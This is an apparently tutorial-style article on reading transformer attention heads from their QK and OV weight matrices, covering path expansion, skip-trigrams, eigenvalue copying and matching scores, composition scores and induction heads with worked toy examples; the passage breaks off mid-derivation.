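# Reading attention head function from QK and OV circuit matrices

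## Attention heads as two matrices

A transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current large language models, keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment of its input. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions in the text. Each head has four learned weight matrices, and multiplying them in pairs gives two matrices. The QK (query and key) matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV (output and value) matrix determines what it copies from there.

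Researchers usually find out what an attention head does by running the model on text and observing the head. Since 2021 they have also tried to work it out from the head's QK and OV matrices alone, using equations from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover the algorithm inside a trained network, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. The team hoped to explain the safety problems of existing models this way, and perhaps to anticipate those of future models. Weights are useful for this because they stay the same whatever the prompt, so anything established from them also applies to inputs that nobody thought to test.

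### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a standard test case in interpretability research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. We represent each token as a column vector t, with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E has one column per vocabulary token, so the product W_E t is the column for that token, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small.

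This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds one vector at each token position. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. The layers contain attention heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each position separately through nonlinear neurons. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum to give the next-token probabilities.

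Because layers only add to the residual stream, one can calculate the connection between any two of them directly from their weights. If an early component writes through a matrix W_O and a later one reads through a matrix W_I, the later component receives the early one's signal multiplied by W_I W_O, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. A set of companion exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, uses one to test whether a later head reads an earlier head's output. The test is to multiply the later head's W_V by the earlier head's W_O and see how large the result is.

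Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Leaving aside some details of normalization, if we rotated the whole 768-dimensional space and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

### From four matrices to two

Let x_j be the residual vector at position j. In GPT-2 small, each head's W_Q, W_K and W_V are 64 × 768 matrices, and its W_O is 768 × 64. To update position i, the head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i and a key k_j = W_K x_j for every j ≤ i (a mask excludes later positions). The dot product of q_i and k_j is the attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights A_ij that sum to one. The head also computes a value v_j = W_V x_j at each position, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the average by W_O.

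Substitution shortens all this. For the score,

q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j

and for the output, since each A_ij is a plain number and W_O can therefore move inside the sum,

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. Queries, keys and values have dropped out. Elhage and colleagues write the second line as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x, where the tensor product sign records that A mixes across positions while W_OV acts on each position's vector separately, and the attention pattern as A = softmax(x^T W_QK x). Where the head takes its information from and what it does with that information are then two separate questions. The only nonlinear step is the softmax, which belongs to the first.

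This structure is hard to see in textbook accounts, which concatenate the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the products gives the same result, so the layer's output is a sum of independent heads.

Notation differs between papers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes vectors as rows, so its OV matrix appears as W_V W_O. It also keeps a scaling factor that the 2021 paper leaves out, as the tutorial *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* points out. Models divide each score by the square root of the head's dimension, so by 8 for a 64-dimensional head. This constant can be folded into W_QK without harm.

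### Expanding a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with toy models that have attention layers and no MLPs. With a single layer of heads, the final residual vector at position i is the embedding plus the heads' outputs. Multiplying by W_U and writing every x as W_E t gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads. This is path expansion: a product of layers becomes a sum in which every term is one route from an input token to the logits. The first term, the direct path, passes through no head at all. It can only express which token tends to follow the present one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term belongs to a single head.

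The matrix in brackets is the full OV circuit. It has one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token the model might predict next. Each entry is the amount by which full attention to the column's token raises or lowers the logit of the row's token. The attention scores expand the same way, into t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j. The matrix in the middle is the full QK circuit, with a row for each destination token (where the head is writing) and a column for each source token (where it is reading). With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens. Neither matrix includes position, which, depending on the model, enters the scores through extra terms.

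Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two tables separately. They imagine running the model once and storing every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV tables are the coefficients.

Deeper models lose some of this simplicity. A second attention layer takes the first layer's output as part of its input, so the expansion gains terms containing the product of two OV matrices, and the second layer's scores depend on first-layer outputs as well as on tokens. MLPs are harder to analyze this way because their nonlinearity prevents this kind of expansion.

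### One head on three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of "keep", "in" and "mind", a two-dimensional residual stream and a head of dimension one. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "keep", (0, 1) for "in" and (0, −1) for "mind". The rows of W_U, in the same order, are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The head has W_Q = (0, 2), W_K = (2, 0) and W_V = (1, 0), and W_O is the column (0, 3).

The queries are 0, 2 and −2 for the three tokens, and the keys are 2, 0 and 0. Their products fill the full QK circuit:

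| Destination | Source "keep" | Source "in" | Source "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "in" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "mind" | −4 | 0 | 0 |

For the OV side, W_V gives 1 for "keep" and 0 for the others. Attending to "keep" therefore writes (0, 3) into the stream, and W_U turns that into logits:

| Output | Source "keep" | Source "in" | Source "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
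| "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "mind" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the input is the (ungrammatical) text "keep mind in", the attention scores at the last position are 4 for "keep" and 0 for each of the other two words. Since e^4 is about 54.6, "keep" gets 54.6 / 56.6, or 0.965 of the attention. The head therefore adds 0.965 × 3 = 2.89 to the logit of "mind", and the direct path adds 1 more. The model gives "mind" a probability of about 96%, against 58% from the direct path alone.

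The large QK entry and the large OV entry share a source token. Together they form "keep ... in, mind", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. A skip-trigram consists of a source token somewhere earlier in the text, a destination token, and an output token that the pair makes more likely. Searching trained one-layer models for large entries turned up many skip-trigrams. One was "Israel ... K, nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Others arose from quirks of tokenization. A tokenizer may store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". At an "R", some heads attended back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

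Skip-trigrams also explain some errors that look senseless from a model's outputs alone. If we add "at" and "bay" to the toy vocabulary and want the head to learn "keep ... at bay" as well, it needs a high score from "at" to "keep", and it needs "keep" to promote "bay". But nothing in the OV table depends on the destination, so the same head now also promotes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". A single head represents a function of three tokens as f1(source, destination) × f2(source, output), and no choice of f1 and f2 produces the wanted phrases without the unwanted ones. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such "bugs" in their models. They suspected that the trade-off benefits the model on balance, but left open how much accuracy the model loses.

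Attention weights sum to one, so sources compete, and a head's effect can change while both tables stay the same. If the text held 55 tokens with a score of 0 instead of two, the weight on "keep" would fall to about a half and the push towards "mind" to 1.5. A token with a score of 10 and an empty OV column would draw nearly all the attention and in effect switch the head off. Elhage and colleagues note in passing that the pattern depends on every candidate source. They also warn that an entry near zero may only mean that another head already performs that function. They compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression from its coefficients. In their view, no algorithmic mystery remains, but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. The claim that no mystery remains seems a little too strong, given the competition between sources.

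### Why the products and not the four matrices

In the toy head, multiply W_Q by 10 and divide W_K by 10. Every score stays the same, although someone who looked at W_Q alone would now think the head ten times as sensitive to its destination token. The general version, which *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out with biases included, allows any invertible matrix A of the head's dimension. Replace W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by A^-T W_K (the inverse of A, transposed), and the product becomes

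(A W_Q)^T (A^-T W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

Similarly, W_V can become B W_V if W_O becomes W_O B^-1. For a 64-dimensional head, B and its query-key counterpart A each have 4,096 free entries, and all the resulting versions of the head give the same model outputs. The version that training produces depends on the random initialization. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the QK and OV products as the canonical description of a head.

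This freedom causes problems when working with the raw matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling W_Q up and W_K down changes their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model computes the same thing. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, faced the problem when they had to match heads between separately trained models to merge them. They first rotated the two residual streams into alignment, then compared heads by the sum of the squared distances between their QK products and between their OV products, which removes the ambiguity in the raw matrices.

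Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which narrows the freedom on the QK side by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The product becomes W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K, where R(Δ) is the rotation for the distance Δ between two tokens, and a matrix A leaves all the scores unchanged only if it is compatible with every such rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) reports that the remaining freedom is one rotation and one positive rescaling for each two-dimensional plane that RoPE rotates. A 64-dimensional head has 32 of these planes. RoPE does not affect the OV side.

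Even the QK product contains information that doesn't affect attention. Adding a constant to every score in the softmax input doesn't change the resulting weights, so a row of the full QK circuit with scores 104, 100, 100 produces the same attention as one with 4, 0, 0. Scores can therefore be safely compared within a row (one destination, different sources) but not between rows, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalize the rows.

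### Rank, eigenvalues and singular values

W_QK and W_OV in GPT-2 small are 768 by 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64 because it passes through the head's 64 dimensions. The part of a residual vector that lies in the other 704 or more dimensions has no effect on what the head copies. The same rank limit applies to the head's two vocabulary tables. Each table has 2.5 billion entries, but both are computed from fewer than 200,000 weights in the head's four matrices, together with the embedding and unembedding that all heads share. The tables are therefore highly regular, and researchers summarize them with two standard decompositions.

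An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. In a full OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue roughly indicates a group of tokens that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them, so eigenvalues are a natural way to score copying.

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of terms σ u v^T, where the v directions are mutually perpendicular, the u directions are too, and the singular values σ are nonnegative. For an OV matrix, each term describes one channel, in which the head reads along v and writes along u with strength σ. There are at most 64 channels. The toy head shows how far the two decompositions can differ. Its OV table has one nonzero singular value, 3, with "keep" as the input and "mind" as the output, but all its eigenvalues are zero because the head maps nothing back to itself.

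### What holds for every input

The toy tables show, without any test data, that if this head puts weight a on "keep" in any text, it adds 3a to the logit of "mind". A weight reading is input-independent in the sense that it covers all inputs, but it is conditional on where the head attends. The OV matrix does not determine where the head attends, and the QK matrix does so only once the competing tokens are known. Bento similarly says that his weight-based measure captures a head's capacity, not its use on a given input.

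The toy claim needs more qualification in a trained language model. Before each layer, layer normalization takes the stream vector z, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies learned gains γ and offsets β, giving ((z − μ)/σ) ⊙ γ + β, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. One can fold every step except the division by σ into the neighbouring weights. Because σ changes from input to input, the "3" in the claim would become 3 divided by a number that cannot be computed from the weights alone.

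Superposition is a separate difficulty. A model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, but the overlaps leave entries in the virtual weights that serve no purpose. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example from a one-layer model that correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits is for the ending "utions", so judging by size alone would give the wrong continuation.

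Researchers test whether a reading describes what a model actually does by intervening on the model while it runs. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value from a run on another input and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component's output or replace it with an average. For the toy head, we can predict the effect of patching exactly because nothing comes after the head. If we replace its output at the last position of "keep mind in" with its output from "mind mind in", the logit of "mind" should fall by 2.89, from 3.89 to 1. In a model with many layers, later components also read the patched vector and may respond to it, so the measured change can differ from the predicted one even if the reading of the head is right.

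## 2021: Detecting copying from eigenvalues

Listing the largest entries of a full OV circuit gives examples of a head's behaviour but doesn't summarise it. Elhage and colleagues wanted a numerical measure of whether a head copies, so they computed one from the circuit's eigenvalues. Copying was the most common behaviour they found in one-layer models. A copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Its QK circuit limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. For instance, one head attended from a dollar sign and backslash back to an earlier "lambda" and predicted "lambda" again, completing the LaTeX command for the Greek letter.

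### From eigenvalues to a score

The full OV circuit is the matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E. Let v be a vector with one weight for each token in the vocabulary. If the head attends to tokens in these proportions, Mv is the resulting change in the logits. When Mv = λv and λ is positive, the tokens in v raise their own logits in the same proportions. These tokens might be one word in several capitalizations, or all tokens that start with a certain letter.

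Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, although no head can attend to a token by a negative amount. With two tokens, A and B, a head might raise the token it attends to by 1 and lower the other by 1. The columns of M are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the vector (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Its signs separate the tokens into two opposing groups. In a real vocabulary, one group might contain singular words and the other plural words, and attending to a word would raise its own group and lower the other.

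When an eigenvalue is negative, attending to a group of tokens lowers that group's logits. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads that attended mostly to the current token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. They suggested that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in pairs a ± bi, when the matrix partly rotates vectors. This happens, for example, when token A promotes token B while B suppresses A.

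The eigenvalue copying score combines all of them:

score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

Each complex pair a ± bi adds 2a to the numerator, because the imaginary parts cancel, and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator. A head scores 1 if all its nonzero eigenvalues are real and positive, −1 if they are all real and negative, and 0 if they sum to zero. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same positive factor doesn't change the score, so the division by σ in layer normalization doesn't affect it.

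Storing M for a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, but there is no need to build it. For any matrices P and R that can be multiplied in both orders, PR and RP have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If PRv = λv, multiplying both sides by R gives RP(Rv) = λ(Rv), so λ is an eigenvalue of RP too. Splitting M at the head's 64 dimensions gives P = W_U W_O and R = W_V W_E, and

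RP = W_V W_E W_U W_O

is only a 64 × 64 matrix. The remaining eigenvalues of M are all zero and add nothing to the score. The product W_E W_U in the middle is the same for every head, so one computation of it serves the whole model. The shortcut does not work for singular values, which generally differ between PR and RP.

### Ten heads out of twelve

By this measure, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model appeared to copy significantly. Elhage and colleagues got the same impression from reading the expanded weights.

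Untrained heads provide a baseline for these scores. Flipping the sign of W_V flips the sign of every eigenvalue, and random initialization makes either sign equally likely, so untrained scores should centre on zero. Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of randomly initialized OV circuits looked like those of Ginibre matrices, which have independent Gaussian entries. The eigenvalues of a large n × n Ginibre matrix fill a disk around zero almost evenly, which gives an estimate of about 1.5/n for the score's standard deviation. For a 64-dimensional head, that is 0.02, so chance alone will almost never produce a head with mostly positive eigenvalues.

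### Where the score goes wrong

Even a perfect score does not guarantee that every token raises its own logit. A two-token circuit with columns (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it scores 1, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1.

This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, 2) and (1, 1), point in nearly the same direction. A alone is (1, 0), which equals (3, 2) − 2 × (1, 1). The matrix keeps (3, 2) as it is and doubles (1, 1), so the result is (3, 2) − 4 × (1, 1) = (−1, −2). If A and B were the only tokens, A's probability would still rise because B's logit falls further, but among thousands of other tokens whose logits stay the same, A's probability would fall.

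A circuit with columns (1, 2) and (−2, 1) has the opposite problem. Both tokens raise their own logits by 1, but the eigenvalues are 1 ± 2i, each with absolute value √5, so the score is 2 / (2√5), or about 0.45. The lower score seems reasonable because attending to A raises B's logit by 2 and A's by only 1.

The score can also be high for a head that has no effect on the output probabilities. If every entry of a 2×2 circuit is 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the score is 1, but the head raises all logits equally and the softmax cancels the change. Subtracting the mean from each column before computing the eigenvalues avoids this.

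Elhage and colleagues considered several other measures. The simplest is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is a token's effect on its own logit. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a positive score means that tokens raise their own logits on average. This average gives a rare token as much weight as "the". The trace alone is also hard to compare between heads because it grows with the size of their weights.

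One can instead count the positive diagonal entries, or use a top-k copy test, which counts the tokens that would be among the k most promoted outputs if the head attended to them. Setting k above 1 allows for variants of the same word with a leading space or different capitalization. Researchers later applied a top-k test to the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small.

These measures can disagree even on tiny circuits. The last row of the table shows a head that copies only grammatical number. The vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "cats" and "dogs", and each matrix entry is 1 if the source and output tokens agree in number and −1 if they differ.

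| Circuit | Eigenvalue score | Trace | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens ranked first in their own column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns (−1, −2), (3, 4) | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Columns (1, 2), (−2, 1) | 0.45 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Columns (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | none (ties) |
| Grammatical number | 1 | 4 | 4 of 4 | none (ties) |

After attending to "cat", the number head boosts "dog" as much as "cat". In a full vocabulary, thousands of singular words would tie, so the head would fail a top-10 test despite its perfect eigenvalue score. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads of this kind, which copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words and so helped the models choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Whether this counts as copying depends on what one wants to detect, and the team was unsure how broadly to define it.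 They kept the eigenvalue score because it agreed with the other measures and with manual inspection, and they treated it as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

### From copying to matching

The same score can test whether a head attends to earlier copies of the current token, which Elhage and colleagues call matching. In the full QK circuit W_E^T W_QK W_E, each diagonal entry is the attention score between a token and another instance of itself, so positive eigenvalues suggest matching. The 64 × 64 shortcut also works here, using W_K W_E W_E^T W_Q^T. The team used the matching and copying scores together to check their explanation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

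Matching scores need more care than copying scores because adding a constant to a row of the QK circuit changes the circuit's eigenvalues but not the attention pattern. Suppose tokens A and B each give the other an attention score of 1 and themselves a score of 0. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the matching score is 0. If we add 10 to every entry, the rows become (10, 11) and (11, 10). Each token still puts 73% of its attention on the other, but the eigenvalues are now 21 and −1, and the matching score rises to 0.91. Subtracting each row's mean first gives a matching score of −1, which is correct for a head that avoids matches.

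A test based on ranks is less sensitive to such constants. *Copy Suppression* (2023) applies one to a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, where the later head's query is computed from what the earlier head has copied. In the table for this pair, each diagonal entry is the later head's score when the copied token and the source token are the same. The test ranks each diagonal entry within its column and takes the median rank over tokens. Adding 10 to the whole table would leave the ranks unchanged, but constants that differ between rows could still change them, because each column compares different queries.

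### A GPT-2 head that avoids its own token

In *The Self Hating Attention Head*, Migliarini (2025) studied head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which attends to related words but not to repetitions of the current one. At "red" it attends to "blue" or "green" earlier in the text, and at "cat" to "dog" or "horse", but it ignores other instances of "red" and "cat". If the text has no other member of the category, the head attends to the start-of-text marker.

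Ablations showed that the head depends on the token embedding and the first MLP layer, and hardly at all on position or the attention heads in layer 0. Migliarini could therefore compute the head's score for any pair of tokens from the weights, using each token's vector after the first MLP layer. The highest-scoring tokens for "red" were variants of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", but not of "red" itself.

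To find the cause, Migliarini split W_QK into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

S = (W_QK + W_QK^T) / 2  and  T = (W_QK − W_QK^T) / 2

For any vector x, x^T T x is zero, so T has no effect on how strongly a vector attends to an identical one. S reproduced the head's behaviour without T. Because S is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors p_i, which we can take to have length 1. The score that S gives to a pair of vectors is

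x^T S y = Σ λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y)

When x and y are the same, each term is λ_i times a square, so a negative eigenvalue can only lower the score, but when they differ, it can raise it. For example, suppose S has eigenvalues 1 and −1 along the two axes, "red" is (1, 0.5) and "blue" is (1, −0.5). The first coordinate represents being a colour, and the second distinguishes red from blue. "Red" scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 with itself and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 with "blue", so the head gives the other colour a higher score.

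Migliarini reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues of S were negative and suggested that this was a structural basis for the behaviour. As a test, Migliarini multiplied the negative eigenvalues by a factor and recomputed the scores. With factors of 0 and −0.5, tokens scored higher with themselves and the semantic groups remained. This supports the explanation of the scores, but the edit changed a table computed from the weights, so it does not show how GPT-2's predictions would change.

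### Why half the eigenvalues are negative

O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, followed up on the count of 33 by computing the eigenvalues of S for all 9,512 heads in fourteen language models. In every head of dimension n, S had exactly 2n nonzero eigenvalues, n positive and n negative. Migliarini's head has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, 64 of each sign. The 33 are the negative ones among the 64 largest in absolute value.

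O'Desky proved that this balance follows from the way heads compute attention scores. Let q = W_Q x and k = W_K x be the query and key of the same vector x. Its score with itself is

x^T S x = q · k = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|²

The right-hand side has n squares with a plus sign and n with a minus sign, one of each for every dimension of the head. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the number of squares with each sign is the same however we write such an expression, as long as the squared quantities are linearly independent. The eigenvalues of S give another way to write it, Σ λ_i (p_i · x)², so n of them are positive and n are negative.

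The squared quantities are independent if the 2n rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent. Almost all choices of weights satisfy this condition as long as 2n does not exceed the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, 2n is 128 and the width is 768. The condition fails if W_Q and W_K are equal, because q − k is then always zero, so S has no negative eigenvalues. The theorem also covers heads with rotary position embedding.

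The smallest case is a head of dimension one, where W_QK = u v^T for two vectors u and v. If we scale u and v to length 1, their sum and difference are eigenvectors of S, and the eigenvalues are

(u · v + |u||v|) / 2  and  (u · v − |u||v|) / 2

Unless u and v are parallel, |u||v| is larger than the absolute value of u · v, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. The toy head for "keep ... in mind" has u = (0, 2) and v = (2, 0), so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. In a head with u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0.1), the two vectors almost match, and the eigenvalues are about 1.0025 and −0.0025. Both heads have one eigenvalue of each sign, but the second head's negative eigenvalue is negligible.

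### Which eigenvalue readings survive

Given this theorem, the number of negative eigenvalues in S cannot explain what a head does. A GPT-2 head that attends strongly to repetitions of the current token also has 64 negative eigenvalues. Finding 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest is also unremarkable, since an even split would give 32.

The sizes of the eigenvalues, and the tokens that lie along their eigenvectors, do differ between heads. Migliarini's rescaling experiment relied on both, so the theorem does not undermine it. O'Desky compared positive and negative eigenvalues in order of size, pairing the largest of each, then the second largest, and so on. The positive eigenvalues were larger in 57% of the heads, the negative ones were larger in 14%, and the rest were close to even. In GPT-2 small, the negative eigenvalues were larger in 29% of heads, so this alone would not make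 Migliarini's head unusual. O'Desky considers such measures useful for sorting heads but says they do not identify what a head computes.

This does not affect the copying and matching scores, because they use the eigenvalues of the circuit itself, not those of its symmetric part. For the one-dimensional head, u v^T has a single nonzero eigenvalue, u · v, which can have either sign. Symmetrizing an OV matrix before computing its eigenvalues would force the same balance, since W_O W_V also passes through n dimensions.

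Singular values have no sign, so the theorem doesn't affect readings based on them either. Darveshi (2025), in *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models*, sorted the heads of several model families, including Qwen3 and Llama 3, by the distribution of the squared singular values of W_QK. Within each group, the average distribution closely followed a gamma distribution. Darveshi left open whether the groups correspond to different functions.

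### Eigenvalues in a two-head model

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applied both scores to a model small enough that they could be checked in other ways. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced the task to a start marker, two names, a repetition of one of them, and a final marker at which the model predicts the other name. The vocabulary had six names and two markers, and the residual stream had eight dimensions. A one-layer model with one head could only split its prediction about evenly between the two names. With two heads of four dimensions each, the model solved the task perfectly.

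The eigenvalues of one head's OV circuit indicated plain copying. For the second head, half the eigenvalues were real and positive, and half were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interpreted this as partly copying the attended name and partly subtracting from the other name's logits. The heads' outputs at the final marker fit this reading. The copying head's output was closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's output was closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name. The separation was imperfect because the second head's output also had a component in the direction of the sum.

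On the QK side, the copying head scored −0.06. Its main eigenvalues were about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i, which sum to −0.6, while their absolute values sum to 10.8. The mixed head scored −0.65, largely because of one eigenvalue near −17.5. Adhikari concluded that the copying head's attention was roughly neutral and that the mixed head's was inhibitory.

These QK scores are much weaker evidence than the OV eigenvalues. Each head has only four dimensions, so the earlier estimate of 1.5/n puts the standard deviation under random weights at about 0.4. That estimate is crude for such a small matrix, but it suggests that even −0.65 could arise by chance. The eigenvalues also depend on all eight rows of the QK circuit, but only the final marker's row affects the answer, because the model answers only at that marker. Finally, the circuit leaves out position. When Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged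 embedding, the copying head's attention pattern looked unchanged, so the head finds the names by their position in the sequence.

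## 2021 to 2022: Composition scores and induction heads

The copying and matching scores describe one head at a time. For models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues also wanted to know which second-layer heads read the output of first-layer heads. Each head in their models typically used 64 of the 768 residual stream dimensions, so two heads could easily not interact.

An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it copies from there.

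### Measuring composition

Call the earlier head h1 and the later head h2. Anything h1 wrote at the key-side position j enters the later head's score, x_i^T W_QK x_j, through the product W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1. For the query side, the QK matrix has to be transposed. The three composition scores are

K-composition = ‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

Q-composition = ‖(W_QK^h2)^T W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

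V-composition = ‖W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_OV^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each score lies between 0 and 1.

The meaning is clearest for heads of dimension one. The earlier head's OV matrix is then o v^T, so it reads along v and writes along o. The later head's QK matrix is q k^T, with queries that read along q and keys that read along k. Their product is

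q k^T o v^T = (k · o) q v^T

The norm of q v^T is |q||v|, so dividing by the norms of the two original matrices leaves |k · o| / (|k||o|). This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head's keys read. If o is (0, 3) and k is (1, 1), the score is 0.71, and it would still be 0.71 if o were (0, 300).

For larger heads, the squared score is an average of squared cosines over all pairs of written and read directions, weighted by the squared singular values. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so random matrices score about √(1/768), or 0.036. Two 64-dimensional heads that used exactly the same 64 dimensions, all equally, would score only 1/√64, or 0.125, so even the largest realistic scores are well below 1.

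Raw composition scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes and found that most heads composed much less than random matrices would. A high score shows that a later head can pick up an earlier head's output, but not what information passes between them or whether the model uses it. Researchers later found the score much less reliable in GPT-2 small.

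### Virtual attention heads

Two heads linked by V-composition behave like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. The earlier head moves information from position m to position j, and the later head moves it on from j to i. The combined attention pattern is A^h2 A^h1, and the combined OV matrix is W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1.

Two previous-token heads in sequence form a virtual head that carries information forward by two positions. The team often saw heads that attended to the previous token but none that attended two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads might already serve that purpose. A virtual head could also attend to something as abstract as the subject of the previous clause.

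A model with 12 heads in each of two layers has 144 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads from different layers, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. The team speculated that larger models might use virtual heads for small tasks, such as tracking whether a text is in the first or third person. An ordinary head has a whole attention pattern and 64 dimensions to copy with, which is a lot for such a task. Q- and K-composition don't create virtual heads, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

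### How an induction head works

In the two-layer model the team examined most closely, the scores suggested K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, which were induction heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention on the current token and the one two back.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text so far is "Dursley met D". The model should predict "urs".

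| Position | Token | Preceding token, written here by the first-layer head | Does it match the query "D"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "D" | none | no |
| 2 | "urs" | "D" | yes |
| 3 | "ley" | "urs" | no |
| 4 | "met" | "ley" | no |
| 5 | "D" | "met" | no |

The previous-token head runs first. At every position, it copies the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream, so the vector at position 2 contains both "urs" and the information that "D" came before it. The induction head's keys read this added information and largely ignore the token at the position itself. Its query at position 5 reads the current token, "D", so it matches the key at position 2, and the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies "urs" from position 2, which raises that token's logit. One step later, the query reads "urs" and matches the key at position 3, so the head promotes "ley".

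If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the special token at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

A one-layer model cannot do this because the key at position 2 would contain only "urs". Unlike the copying heads in one-layer models, an induction head does not rely on learned statistics about which tokens are likely to follow others, so it can complete even token pairs that never occurred together in training.

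Models that store position in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, can form an induction head in another way. An earlier head can find the previous "D" and copy its position, and the later head can then query for the position after it. That would show up as Q-composition. The team's models added position information only when computing queries and keys, so they could not form induction heads this way.

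### Checking the mechanism in the weights

To test this explanation, Elhage and colleagues expanded the second-layer attention scores into paths, as they had done for the logits. With a single first-layer head h1, the residual vector at position j after the first layer is

W_E t_j + Σ_m A_jm W_OV^h1 W_E t_m

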